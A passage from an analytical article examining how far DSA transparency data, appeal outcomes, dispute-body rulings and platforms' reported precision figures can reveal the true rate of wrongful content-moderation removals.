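The records are most useful for tracking one platform over time, once a researcher has checked the platform's totals against its periodic report. They are less reliable for comparing platforms.

Categories give a rough idea of what a platform restricts, although the choice of category is partly arbitrary. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that the category for "other" violations of a platform's terms covers nudity, adult sexual material and goods the platform doesn't permit, which overlap with more specific categories such as prohibited products. Every breach of a specific rule also breaches the terms, so a platform can truthfully choose the vague label. The July 2025 format also dropped the separate category for pornography and sexualised content, so a fall in that category around then needn't mean platforms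 removed less of that content.

The speed of moderation is hard to measure from these statements. The delay is the time between the date of posting and the date of the restriction, but for a banned account the first date may be the day the user registered, so a ban imposed within an hour of an offence can appear as a delay of several years. Comparing older and newer content can also mislead. Kaushal and colleagues found an average delay of 3.9 days for content posted after the database opened and 457.9 days for older content, and thought that moderation might have become faster. Much of the difference arose because their sample ended 64 days after the opening, so newer content could not have a longer delay than that, while older content could.

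Sudden changes in the statements are easy to see but often hard to explain. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, examined 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024 to see whether the eight social platforms moderated differently around the European Parliament elections in June. They tracked the daily number of statements and the delay before each restriction, and found no meaningful change. For the most prominent spikes, they then compared each field on the day of the spike with the same field in the two weeks before and after.

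This worked well for YouTube on 30 September 2024. The extra statements concerned fraudulent advertisements, and YouTube had marked the decisions as manual, unlike those on ordinary days. For TikTok on 10 May, Tessa and colleagues could establish that the platform had suspended many accounts for using the service in unintended ways, but the explanations were too generic to show what had prompted the suspensions.

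A spike like TikTok's might reveal a faulty filter. If an update caused the nudity filter to remove medical drawings, nudity removals would jump. But a flood of pornographic spam would cause the same jump, and the records for the two events could match in every field. A filter that had always removed medical drawings would cause no jump.

### Why the records can't give an error rate

Suppose two platforms each remove a million posts. One removes 10,000 of them by mistake and the other 400,000. If both are confident in their filters, they could file identical records, because each record contains the platform's reasons and no independent judgement of the post. No statistical analysis of those records alone could then show which platform made more mistakes, however many records there were.

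Even a complete set of records would therefore give only the number of blocks, not the false discovery rate or the false positive rate. The periodic reports count complaints and reversals only as totals, so a reversal cannot be matched to a particular statement.

The errors that researchers have found in the database are in how platforms report their decisions. When X labels almost everything it restricts as synthetic media, or reports human decisions at an implausible speed, the record is probably wrong, but the removal may have been correct. Similarly, Facebook's and Instagram's records agree well with their periodic reports, but this doesn't show whether the removals were justified.

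### Could language models fill the gap?

Because so many explanations are boilerplate, several researchers have tried to infer from platforms' published policies which rule probably lay behind each decision. One group used language models to find the relevant sections of a platform's terms and explain statements using those sections. Eßer and Spanakis, whose work Ranucci and colleagues summarise, matched TikTok's statements to the closest clause in its policies. After annotating 100 statements, they concluded that both the statements and the clauses were often too broad to be informative.

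Ranucci and colleagues studied how well the database's categories fit the rules that platforms write. They collected 447 policy documents from 31 large services and split them into passages. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, assign categories to each passage and quote the words that justified its choice. One of the researchers, who had no legal training, labelled 75 passages without seeing the model's answers.

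The model and the annotator agreed poorly. Of the categories the model assigned, 29.8% matched the annotator's, and the model found 42.5% of those the annotator had chosen. For the "other" category, the match was 12%. With only one annotator, we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from the model's errors, the annotator's errors, or overlapping categories. Ranucci and colleagues therefore treat the model's output as exploratory and rely more on overlaps visible in the published format. They also cite the 99.8% figure from Kaushal and colleagues as the share of statements in the "other" category, but it is the share that cited the platform's terms as the ground, which is a separate field.

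Better models would probably do this more accurately, which could help users understand a vague notice, but they still wouldn't reveal wrongful blocks. For the nurse's drawing, a perfect system would find the clause on nudity and perhaps the exception for medical images beneath it, but it couldn't tell whether the exception applied without seeing the drawing. It might even make a wrongful removal look better justified than it was by supplying a specific reason where the platform had given none.

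### Checking the records against internal data

The other proposal is to compare the public records with platforms' internal records. Tessa and other researchers suggested this in 2025. The 2026 study by Trujillo and colleagues, which builds on that work, did the part that outsiders can do by comparing the database with the periodic reports. Comparing either with internal logs would show which of Snapchat's two totals is right and whether X's decisions really involved no automation.

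Internal data could also make it possible to estimate an error rate, because it includes the content missing from the public database. Every statement has an identifier that is unique within the platform. If the platform can trace that identifier to the post, an auditor could sample statements at random from the public database, obtain the posts and have reviewers judge each one against the platform's rules. The share of removals judged wrongful would estimate the false discovery rate, whether or not anyone had appealed.

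This would work only for platforms whose records are reasonably complete. A random sample of YouTube's statements would be almost entirely about advertisements and would miss most of its removals of user content. A sample of X's statements would miss every restriction X made under its own rules. The auditor would have to sample from these platforms' internal logs instead and use the public database to check that the logs were complete.

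Article 40 of the DSA allows approved researchers to request data from very large platforms, and the Commission's FAQ describes this as a way to see the content behind particular statements. Ranucci and colleagues report that this access has not been reliable so far. Trujillo and colleagues recommend improvements to the public records, such as more mandatory fields, clearer definitions of automation and automatic checks before publication. These changes would make the counts more trustworthy, but the records would still not include the post or the result of an appeal.

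## How often are moderation decisions reversed on appeal?

The platforms' periodic reports give totals for the outcomes of user complaints, but the statements of reasons don't show what happened after a complaint. Since the DSA took effect, platforms have reversed about 30% of the decisions that users contested through internal complaints. Dispute bodies handle far fewer cases and rule for the user much more often. Neither rate measures the share of blocks that were wrong, because users choose which decisions to contest, and some complain about posts that the platform left up. Dispute bodies also often rule without seeing the post.

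### What the EU template counts

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out the common template that platforms have used since July 2025. The template sorts the results of internal complaints under four headings. "Upheld" means the original decision stood, "reversed" means the platform withdrew it, and "partially reversed" means the platform changed only part of it. "Omitted" covers complaints that never led to a decision, for example because the user withdrew the complaint after reaching an agreement.

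If the nurse from the earlier example complained and the platform restored the drawing, the case would count as reversed. Restoring it behind an age limit would presumably be a partial reversal. But if an employee fixed the problem informally and the nurse withdrew the complaint, the case would count as "omitted", so the platform's reversal rate would not include a mistake it had corrected.

Platforms rarely report partial reversals. Of the eight social platforms that Trujillo and colleagues compared for the second half of 2025, only Pinterest reported any, and they made up 0.5% of its appeals. The other seven probably replaced some removals with milder measures, so they may be counting such outcomes as full reversals or as upheld decisions.

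The template's total also combines very different kinds of complaints. Users can contest a removal, reduced visibility, a suspended account or a lost source of income, and people who reported a post as illegal can complain that the platform did nothing about it. When a complaint of the second kind succeeds, the platform has corrected a missed violation rather than a wrongful block.

Combining complaints about restrictions with complaints about posts left up can change the reversal rate considerably. Suppose a platform decides 1,000 complaints. It reverses 80 of the 800 about restrictions and 120 of the 200 about posts it left up. Its overall reversal rate is 20%, but the rate for restrictions is only 10%. The template also includes the number of new restrictions a platform imposed because of complaints, which gives a rough idea of how many reversals led to restrictions.

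As part of their work, some organisations file complaints about posts that platforms left up. HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) describes a test in which the organisation reported illegal content to very large platforms between April 2024 and July 2025. The test included 134 internal complaints.

Invalid appeals can also distort a reversal rate. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* covers 153 appeals from people who had reported content on Tumblr, which Automattic owns. Automattic approved one, rejected eight and classed 144 as invalid because they didn't contest an earlier decision on a report. The reversal rate is 11% without the invalid appeals and less than 1% with them.

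### How often platforms reverse themselves

Users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal processes, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

A more detailed breakdown covers the second half of 2025, the first period under the common template. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, combined the reports of the very large platforms. They had wholly or partly reversed 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome, or 39.1%. The rates for individual services range widely:

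| Service | Internal complaints (millions) | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 | not disclosed |
| TikTok | 15.4 | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.51 | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.43 | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.13 | 11.8% |

Google Search had more complaints than any other service but disclosed no outcomes, so the 39.1% reversal rate excludes it. If Google Search had decided all 17.8 million of its complaints, the combined rate would be between 28% (if it rejected every one) and 56% (if it granted every one). TikTok accounts for about 40% of the known reversals, but the rate without TikTok would still be 35.5%.

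The shopping services reverse most decisions that sellers contest, but this doesn't mean that most of those decisions were wrong. In the 2023 sample mentioned earlier, Google Shopping's most common reason for a restriction was promotional text laid over a product picture. A seller who removes the text and then complains may get the listing back. If the platform records that as a reversal, a correct decision will look like a mistake.

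Low reversal rates are just as hard to interpret. YouTube's rate may be lower than TikTok's because YouTube makes fewer mistakes, reviews appeals more strictly, or receives more appeals from people whose posts did break the rules.

All these figures come from the platforms themselves, and they also depend on how Maynard combined them. Google files several reports for each service, such as separate ones for advertisements, and Maynard adds them together. Services differ in what they count as a complaint, but Maynard's dashboard leaves out the notes in which platforms explain their numbers. Platforms can also revise their reports. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced the February version on 1 April. Maynard's dataset dates from 13 May, late enough to include the revision.

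The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists newer reports from most very large services. TikTok's report for the first half of 2026 shows about 104 million removals, 94.1% of them automated and without human review, according to Social Media Today. Article 20 of the DSA bars platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone. A person may therefore first become involved in one of TikTok's automated removals when someone complains about it, which could help explain why so many complaints succeed.

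### Suspensions for unfounded complaints

Under Article 23, a platform must temporarily stop processing complaints from people who often file manifestly unfounded ones, after warning them. Maynard counted 1,654,304 such suspensions in the second half of 2025, of which YouTube imposed 1,516,915. Over the same period, the platforms together imposed 827,144 suspensions for posting manifestly illegal content and 438 for unfounded notices.

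YouTube's suspension count is very large for a service that reported 7.0 million complaints. Even if suspended users had filed every complaint that YouTube rejected, they would have averaged only about four rejected complaints per suspension. YouTube may suspend users after just a few unfounded complaints, or its count may include people whose complaints aren't in the total.

These suspensions could raise YouTube's reversal rate without any change in its moderation. YouTube reversed its decision in about 673,000 complaints in the half-year. If each suspension prevented one complaint in the next half-year that YouTube would have rejected, and everything else stayed the same, YouTube would reverse its decision in 673,000 of 5.5 million complaints, or 12.2% instead of 9.6%. The number of complaints would also fall by more than a fifth, which could be mistaken for a rise in user satisfaction.

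Some of the suspended users will probably have posts wrongly removed during the suspension. If YouTube doesn't process their complaints, those mistakes won't appear among its reversals.

### What Appeals Centre Europe decided

Users can also take a case to a dispute body, but few do. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Dispute bodies ruled on 7,770 cases in that period, 85.5% of them against the platform.

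That percentage may include many default decisions, in which a dispute body rules for the user because the platform didn't supply the content. The EU template doesn't list them separately. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the larger dispute bodies, publishes enough detail to show how much they matter. It began with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded to review its moderation decisions, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act*.

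The Centre handles disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and is free for users. It checks that a case is within its scope, then asks the platform for the content. Its reviewers decide whether the platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions, which is the same standard that defines a wrongful block. If the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the Centre may make a default decision. If a post is still online, the Centre can use the link the user provided instead.

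Appeals Centre Europe overturned 1,714 platform decisions and upheld 1,193 after reviewing the content, according to its *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026. That is a reversal rate of 59% (1,714 of 2,907). The Centre made another 7,378 decisions by default. Counting those as reversals raises the rate to 88% (9,092 of 10,285).

The effect differs by type of dispute. The table below uses the Centre's rounded totals, so the last two columns are approximate:

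| What the user contested | Cases reviewed | Overturned after review | Default decisions | Decided for the user, defaults included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed content | nearly 600 | 52% | 1,200 | 84% |
| Content left up | more than 2,100 | 63% | 1,100 | 75% |
| Suspended account | fewer than 150 | 35% | 5,000 | 98% |

Account suspensions have the lowest reversal rate when the Centre sees the content, and the highest when default decisions are included. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. The Centre asks platforms for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but says they sometimes reply that they can't find it or send something of little use, such as the text of the user's profile. In some cases, platforms argue that suspensions for repeated violations fall outside Article 21.

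So few suspensions were reviewed that the 35% is weak evidence about the rest. Platforms may find it easier to supply the content when a ban followed one clear violation than when it rests on a long history. The unreviewed suspensions could therefore be mistaken more or less often than the reviewed ones, and the default decisions don't show which.

Default decisions also make it hard to follow the Centre's results over time. Appeals Centre Europe's first *Transparency Report* (2025) covered November 2024 to August 2025, so it overlaps with the second by five months. Its headline figure, that the Centre had overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions, also combined reviewed and default cases, as TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* shows. The Centre began accepting disputes about suspensions in June 2025, and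 these made up 44% of eligible disputes in the second report, so the rise to 88% doesn't necessarily mean that platforms got worse.

Cooperation can also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of moderation. During the first report's period, YouTube supplied no content, and the Centre decided only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes. In the news story *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, YouTube said the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data. The two later signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube began sending content.

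### Wrongful removals among the reviewed cases

Roughly three-quarters of the cases that the Centre reviewed concerned posts that platforms had left up, so even the 59% mostly measures something other than wrongful blocking. More than 1,000 of those cases came from three organisations that campaign against hate speech, and the Centre overturned the platform in 68% of them. In another set of disputes, about racist comments on Instagram after a football match, it overturned all 20 cases it had reviewed. The three organisations look for posts that clearly break the rules, so their success doesn't show how often platforms wrongly leave ordinary reported posts online.

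For removed content, the Centre's figures by platform add up to 306 decisions overturned and 285 upheld, a reversal rate of 52%. The rate was 55% for Facebook, 49% for TikTok and 47% for Instagram. With only 83 TikTok cases and 167 Instagram cases, chance could easily explain these differences. The breakdown doesn't include YouTube, so it can't be used as an outside check on YouTube's low internal reversal rate.

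The results also vary by rule. The Centre overturned 65 of 100 removals under policies on restricted goods and services, but 111 of 229 (48%) under policies on adult nudity and sexual activity, the kind of rule applied to the nurse's drawing. In one of the nudity cases, a photographer in Czechia contested the removal of an artistic nude from Facebook. The nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The Centre recommended restoring the photo for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026, about three months after the photographer submitted the dispute. The Centre counts this as an overturned decision, though it might be a partial reversal under the EU template.

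The Commission also gives a figure of 52%, but it is the share of closed cases in which dispute bodies overturned the platforms' decisions. These bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. The Commission doesn't say how many of these reversals were default decisions.

### User Rights and what happens after a ruling

The rate is similarly high at User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, which found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and the other contributors work for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and advice. The underlying report covers 8,749 cases about TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, LinkedIn and Pinterest, of which User Rights declared 4,281 inadmissible,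 according to its *Article 21 of the DSA in Practice*.

Missing content also affects these results. In disputes over restricted content where the platform should have supplied the material, User Rights decided 66% without the information it needed for a full review. Nearly all of those rulings went to the user. In cases with a substantive legal review, User Rights rejected the platform's assessment 72.1% of the time. The 66% covers only one group of disputes, so it doesn't show how much of the 84.4% was procedural.

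User Rights' 72.1% is well above Appeals Centre Europe's 59%, but the two bodies handle different mixes of platforms and complaints. For example, User Rights handles LinkedIn cases, and the Centre handles YouTube cases. The gap doesn't show that one body is more generous to users than the other.

Other dispute bodies have also had trouble getting information. RTR, one of the five that had published reports, found that a complicated process for registering with platforms hindered cooperation in about 44% of its admissible cases.

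Platforms don't have to follow a ruling for the user, so it often changes nothing. User Rights measures how often the content ended up being treated as it had recommended, which was nearly 90% of cases for TikTok but only about 13% for Meta's platforms. These figures include disputes that the platform settled early and those in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so Meta probably carried out an even smaller share of the rulings against it. A second measure is how often users got what they wanted, such as a restored post. This was 69% for TikTok, 53% for LinkedIn and below 7% for Meta.

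Appeals Centre Europe has less information about what happens to its rulings. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three campaign organisations and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. The EU template requires platforms to report the percentage of rulings against them that they implement, so their periodic reports should eventually make implementation easier to track.

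### Why users win so often

Much of the difference between the highest outside figures and the rest comes from cases with missing evidence. At Appeals Centre Europe, including default decisions raises the figure from 59% to 88%. The centre issues these decisions when a platform fails to supply the content, which is a serious problem for the user, but it does not judge whether the post broke the rules.

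This explanation works less well for internal complaints, since the platform reviews its own decision and normally has access to the post. But it may still lack the user's side of the story. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes the Commission's preliminary finding that Meta's appeal process doesn't let users explain their case or provide supporting evidence. Meta disputes this. If the Commission is right, the nurse, for instance, could not have explained that the drawing was health advice, and Meta may be upholding some mistakes because the reviewer doesn't know the context. This would make the internal reversal rate too low.

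A platform may also reverse a decision without concluding that it was wrong. At the start of a case, User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider. Platforms changed their decisions at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases, but the rate was over half at one platform and about 2% at another. Different error rates could explain some of that gap, but different policies on when to concede seem more likely, particularly as platforms have to pay for the proceedings. Internal reviews could differ in the same way, because restoring a borderline post may take less work than examining it carefully and avoids a further dispute.

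Another possibility is that people mainly contest decisions they have good reason to think are wrong. Few decisions lead to complaints. TikTok had about six complaints for every 100 restrictions that it reported imposing on its own initiative under its terms, and Snapchat had fewer than one. These ratios are rough because some of the complaints concerned other kinds of decisions. If users who broke the rules usually accept the decision and users who followed the rules complain, a platform with few errors could still have a high reversal rate.

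But selection can also work the other way. Complaining to the platform is free, and people whose accounts earn money have a reason to try even when they know they broke the rules. YouTube, at least, seems to receive many complaints it considers baseless, judging by its 1.5 million suspensions. Some people with a good case will also give up or never learn that they can appeal. Appeals Centre Europe says platforms do too little to tell users about dispute bodies, so the people who reach it may be unusually determined or well informed.

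A dispute body's judgement may also be wrong. Platforms pay for the proceedings, so the bodies have a financial interest in attracting users, although Appeals Centre Europe agreed with the platform in 41% of the cases it reviewed. Rules about nudity or hate speech also leave room for honest disagreement. If most removals that reach the Centre are borderline, a reversal rate of about half could partly reflect how often competent reviewers read the same rule differently.

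Even so, platforms clearly make many mistakes. Selection can inflate the percentage of complaints that succeed, but it can't cause a platform to reverse a correct decision. Some of the 17.7 million reversals in the second half of 2025 concerned posts that had been left up, and others may have been correct decisions that platforms reversed out of leniency or because a listing had been corrected. Unless these cases make up nearly all of the total, platforms wrongly blocked millions of items in six months and later restored them.

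## How often do platforms say their own removals are wrong?

Reversals cover only decisions that someone contested. Platforms in the EU must also publish figures on how accurate their automated moderation is, whether or not anyone complained. In reports for the second half of 2025, the share of automated removals that were wrong ranges from 0.2% at X to nearly 14% for user content on YouTube. Meta separately estimates that about one in ten of its removals worldwide is a mistake. The EU figures are hard to compare because platforms seem to have tested very different sets of items. Meta explains its measure better, but it also supplies the people who judge the removals and writes the rules they apply.

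### What the EU template requires

Article 15 of the DSA requires providers to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. In a 2024 regulation, the European Commission defined these indicators as accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all decisions to remove content or leave it up that were correct. In the earlier example of a million requests, the system correctly blocked 4,500 and correctly allowed 990,025, so its accuracy was 99.5%, even though more than half of its blocks were mistakes.

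A platform must give the three numbers separately for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier. Very large platforms must also break them down by official EU language. Every platform must justify its choice of indicators and describe how it calculated them, in up to 5,000 characters. The regulation also lists other indicators that a platform may discuss, including the false positive rate and the false discovery rate. The false discovery rate is one minus precision, so it would add no information. Readers could also calculate the false positive rate from the three compulsory numbers if a platform measured all three on the same items.

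The instructions don't specify which items a platform should test. They refer to accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", but recall is meaningless if measured only on removed posts. That set contains no violations the system missed, so recall would always be 100%, and accuracy would equal precision. To measure recall, a platform has to look for violations among the posts it left up. It could search all of them, only those that users reported, or only those that a classifier had already flagged as suspicious, and each choice would probably give a different result.

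The compulsory numbers also leave out the accuracy of human moderators, which platforms may report voluntarily. Davy, who used to work on trust and safety data at the design company Canva, criticises this narrow scope in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* and calls the accuracy information platforms have published under Article 15 essentially meaningless. Davy also points out that the 2024 regulation prescribed a format without defining the measures.

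### The figures for late 2025

Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall figures from the eight social platforms' reports. The last column of the table gives the share of tested items that must have broken the rules if a platform's three numbers all describe the same items. The reports don't include this share.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
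| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | over 100% (impossible) |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.8% | 98.65% | about 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.27% | 99.96% | about 59% |

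Facebook's and Instagram's accuracy can't be exactly 100% if their systems miss violations, so Meta has presumably rounded it.

According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity*, the common template makes the volume of moderation decisions easy to compare across platforms. Comparing their accuracy is much harder, partly because platforms break down their figures by language differently. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, but X covered only seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content.

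### Why accuracy near 100% means little

If 1% of posts break the rules, a system that removes nothing is 99% accurate. YouTube's figures for user content imply that 1.08% of the tested items broke the rules, so a system that left everything up would have scored 98.92%, exactly the accuracy YouTube reported.

The implied share comes from adding up the two kinds of mistake. Write A for accuracy, Q for precision, R for recall and p for the share of items that violate the rules. The system misses p(1 − R) of all items. It rightly removes pR, and for every Q right removals it makes 1 − Q wrong ones, so it wrongly removes pR(1 − Q)/Q. Together, the mistakes must equal 1 − A, which gives:

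**p = (1 − A) / ((1 − R) + R(1 − Q)/Q)**

For YouTube's user content, 1 − A is 0.0108 and the lower part of the fraction is 0.9987, so p is 1.08%.

It is implausible that 96% of all TikTok posts break its rules, so TikTok more likely tested its systems on items that they had already removed or found suspicious. Pinterest and X may have done the same. TikTok's numbers also imply that its systems removed about 60% of the acceptable items in the test. That false positive rate would be disastrous for ordinary posts, but it might be unremarkable for the few acceptable items in a set of suspicious ones.

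Snapchat's three figures can't all come from the same set of items. With a precision of 94% and a recall of 95%, accuracy can't fall below about 90%, whatever the mix of items, yet Snapchat reported 84%. It may have measured accuracy on a different set, or averaged the results of several systems. Averaging could also distort the other platforms' implied shares, so the last column is more useful for checking whether the figures are consistent than for estimating how many posts break the rules.

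YouTube's recall of 0.15%, which appears as 0.0015 in the data, is the oddest figure in the table. Out of a million items, about 10,800 would break the rules, and the automated systems would catch 16 of them and wrongly remove about three others. But Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the first half of that year, states that automated systems detect the overwhelming majority of violating content on YouTube. Both can be true only if they count different things. When calculating recall, YouTube may count only the videos a system removed by itself as caught, and those it passed to a human reviewer as missed. This is a guess, and YouTube also filed ranges where the template called for single values. Whatever the explanation, YouTube's 0.15% and TikTok's 93.8% are very unlikely to measure the same thing.

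### One company, six measures

Google's report, the last before the common template, shows how much the choice of measure can vary even within one company:

| Service | What Google measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | Correct automated decisions in a random sample of user contributions | 88% |
| Search | Precision of newer spam detection | about 99% |
| Play, user reviews | Precision when the model launched | at least 90% |
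| Shopping | Actions overturned on appeal, as a share of all actions | under 0.05% |
| Advertisements | Fully automated decisions overturned after human review | 0.17% |
| YouTube | Share of views that went to violating videos | 0.10% to 0.15% |

YouTube's measure, the share of views that go to violating videos, can't detect wrongful removals. If YouTube deleted every video, the measure would be a perfect 0%. The Shopping figure is low mainly because sellers appealed fewer than 0.07% of the automated actions. Google reversed the action in 71% of the appeals it closed.

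The Maps method is the most informative. People checked a random sample of everything users contributed, including what the system had left up, and Google published the margin of error (81% to 92%). It also gave results by language, which ranged from 94% for Greek and Norwegian down to 72% for Maltese, a gap the overall figure doesn't show. But accuracy counts both kinds of mistake together, so the 12% of decisions that were wrong could be mostly fake reviews that stayed up or mostly honest reviews that Google took down.

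### Meta's audit of its own removals

Davy recounts that in 2019 a group of experts commissioned by Facebook urged the company to publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate these figures, although it already used them internally. Meta released its first worldwide precision figures in December 2025.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines precision as the estimated share of the content Meta acted against that really violated its rules. To estimate it, reviewers label samples of that content as violating or not. Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. If Meta draws the items at random, this is an audit sample, which has a great advantage over appeals because it includes people who never complained. It also covers decisions by human moderators, which the EU figures leave out. Meta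 says the measure covers "the majority" of its enforcement actions under its Community Standards, but does not specify the rest or give the sample sizes.

Meta estimates its wrongful removals separately for each policy area, according to its *False Positive Volume* (2025). Suppose it removes 200 million items as spam with 95% precision, and 8 million for violence and incitement with 70% precision. It would then have made 10 million mistakes on spam and 2.4 million on violence and incitement, or 12.4 million in all. Applying the spam precision to both areas would put the violence and incitement mistakes at only 0.4 million. Where an area has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of a broader category, so an unusually high error rate in a small policy area could go unnoticed.

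In *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, Nightingale reports an estimate of more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 53 million in total.

### One in ten and one in a thousand

Meta announced that mistaken removals that quarter made up about one in ten of its removals and affected fewer than one post in 1,000. The count of mistakes links these two rates. If 53 million mistakes were about a tenth of all removals, Meta removed roughly 500 million items. Users produced "hundreds of billions" of items in the same quarter. If that means 200 billion, a low reading of the phrase, Meta removed about 0.25% of all items and wrongly removed about 0.03%, or one in 3,800.

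The share of all posts wrongly removed can be tiny even when many removals are mistakes. If half of Meta's 500 million removals had been mistakes, it would still have wrongly removed only 0.125% of the 200 billion.

Neither number measures the risk for a nurse who posts a drawing of a breast check. Most of the hundreds of billions of items are things like holiday photos and birthday wishes, which a nudity filter is unlikely to remove. The share of medical images wrongly removed could be many times the average, and a platform-wide total wouldn't show it.

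Meta's worldwide figures also look worse than the ones it filed in the EU. On Instagram, 3% of automated removals in the EU were wrong (97% precision), compared with nearly 13% of all removals worldwide (just over 87% precision). Human moderators might make more mistakes than the automated systems, or Meta might do worse outside Europe. The figures also cover different periods, and Meta may have used different samples. An estimate of Instagram's error rate based on either figure could therefore be off by a factor of about four.

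### The bug in late 2025

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had more than doubled the number of false positives "during a very brief period" of the fourth quarter of 2025. Meta says the rate of mistakes was otherwise consistent. It doesn't explain in the announcement what the bug did, how long it lasted or whether the posts were restored.

An episode like this can be hard to see in a quarterly average. At the third quarter's pace, Meta wrongly removed about 4 million posts a week. If the bug doubled that for one week, Meta wrongly removed 4 million more posts, but the total for the 13-week quarter rose by only 8%. Daily or weekly figures would be much more useful for finding such faults in a deployed filter.

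Precision then held steady or improved. At the end of the first half of 2026, it averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). On Instagram, the share of wrong removals had fallen from nearly 13% to about 8% in under a year.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake

Meta's reviewers judge the samples against Meta's own policies. That is the right standard for a wrongful block, but the result depends on how the reviewers apply it. Suppose true precision is 90%. If reviewers mislabel 5% of items at random, in both directions, they will measure about 86%, because correct removals far outnumber wrongful ones. But if they tend to trust the original decision, and accept three in ten wrongful removals as correct, they will measure 93%. Meta acknowledges that labelling errors could affect its results. Its published margin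 of error doesn't account for them, because it covers only sampling error.

Changes in labelling have already affected another of Meta's measures, prevalence, which is the share of content views that go to violating material. Meta also estimates prevalence from labelled samples. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose by about half in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to better training for reviewers and changes in how they work, and there was no evidence that users saw more nudity. Precision could shift in the same way if the people who label removals received similar training.

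Meta has also begun using AI to help measure prevalence. It hasn't announced the same for precision, where using AI would be risky if similar models made the removals. A model that mistakes the nurse's drawing for pornography may well make the same mistake when it checks the removal, and the error would be counted as a correct decision.

### Fewer mistakes without better decisions

Meta loosened its moderation in January 2025 to allow more speech, and later credited "more targeted deployment of automated systems" with reducing mistakes. Its weekly enforcement mistakes had fallen by more than 90% by the third quarter, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*.

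A platform can achieve such a drop just by removing less. If 10% of its removals are always wrong, cutting removals from a million a week to 100,000 cuts mistakes from 100,000 to 10,000, a 90% drop. In explaining the count, Meta notes that more enforcement produces more false positives at the same precision. Since Meta published no precision figure for January 2025, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better decisions. Better decisions and fewer removals both mean fewer wrongful removals for users, but removing less may also leave more violations online.

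Rewriting the rules can have a similar effect on precision. Suppose that out of 1,000 nudity removals, 900 are correct, 60 are medical images that the rules permit, and 40 are other mistakes. Precision is 90%. If the platform then drops the exception for medical images, precision on the same 1,000 removals rises to 96%. The filter hasn't changed, and the nurse's drawing is still gone, but its removal no longer counts as a mistake. Loosening a rule can lower precision, because removals that used to be correct become wrongful if the platform doesn't update the filter.

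Checking recall as well as precision can help show when a stricter rule has raised precision. Once the exception is gone, every medical image that the filter leaves up counts as a missed violation, so recall may fall as precision rises. Meta's worldwide measure includes precision but not recall. A more direct check would be to have reviewers judge the same sample of removals under both the old and new rules. If the reviewers were consistent, any difference between the two results would come from the rules.

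## What can appeal figures prove about the true rate of wrongful blocking?

Outsiders can't repeat Meta's audit, because they can't see the posts that Meta removed. But many platforms publish how many items they block, how many appeals they decide and how many decisions they reverse. From those three totals, anyone can calculate the lowest and highest possible share of blocks that were wrong. The range is usually very wide. Narrowing it requires knowing who appeals, which few researchers have studied, or checking a random sample of blocks, which takes less work than it sounds.

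### The lowest and highest possible rates

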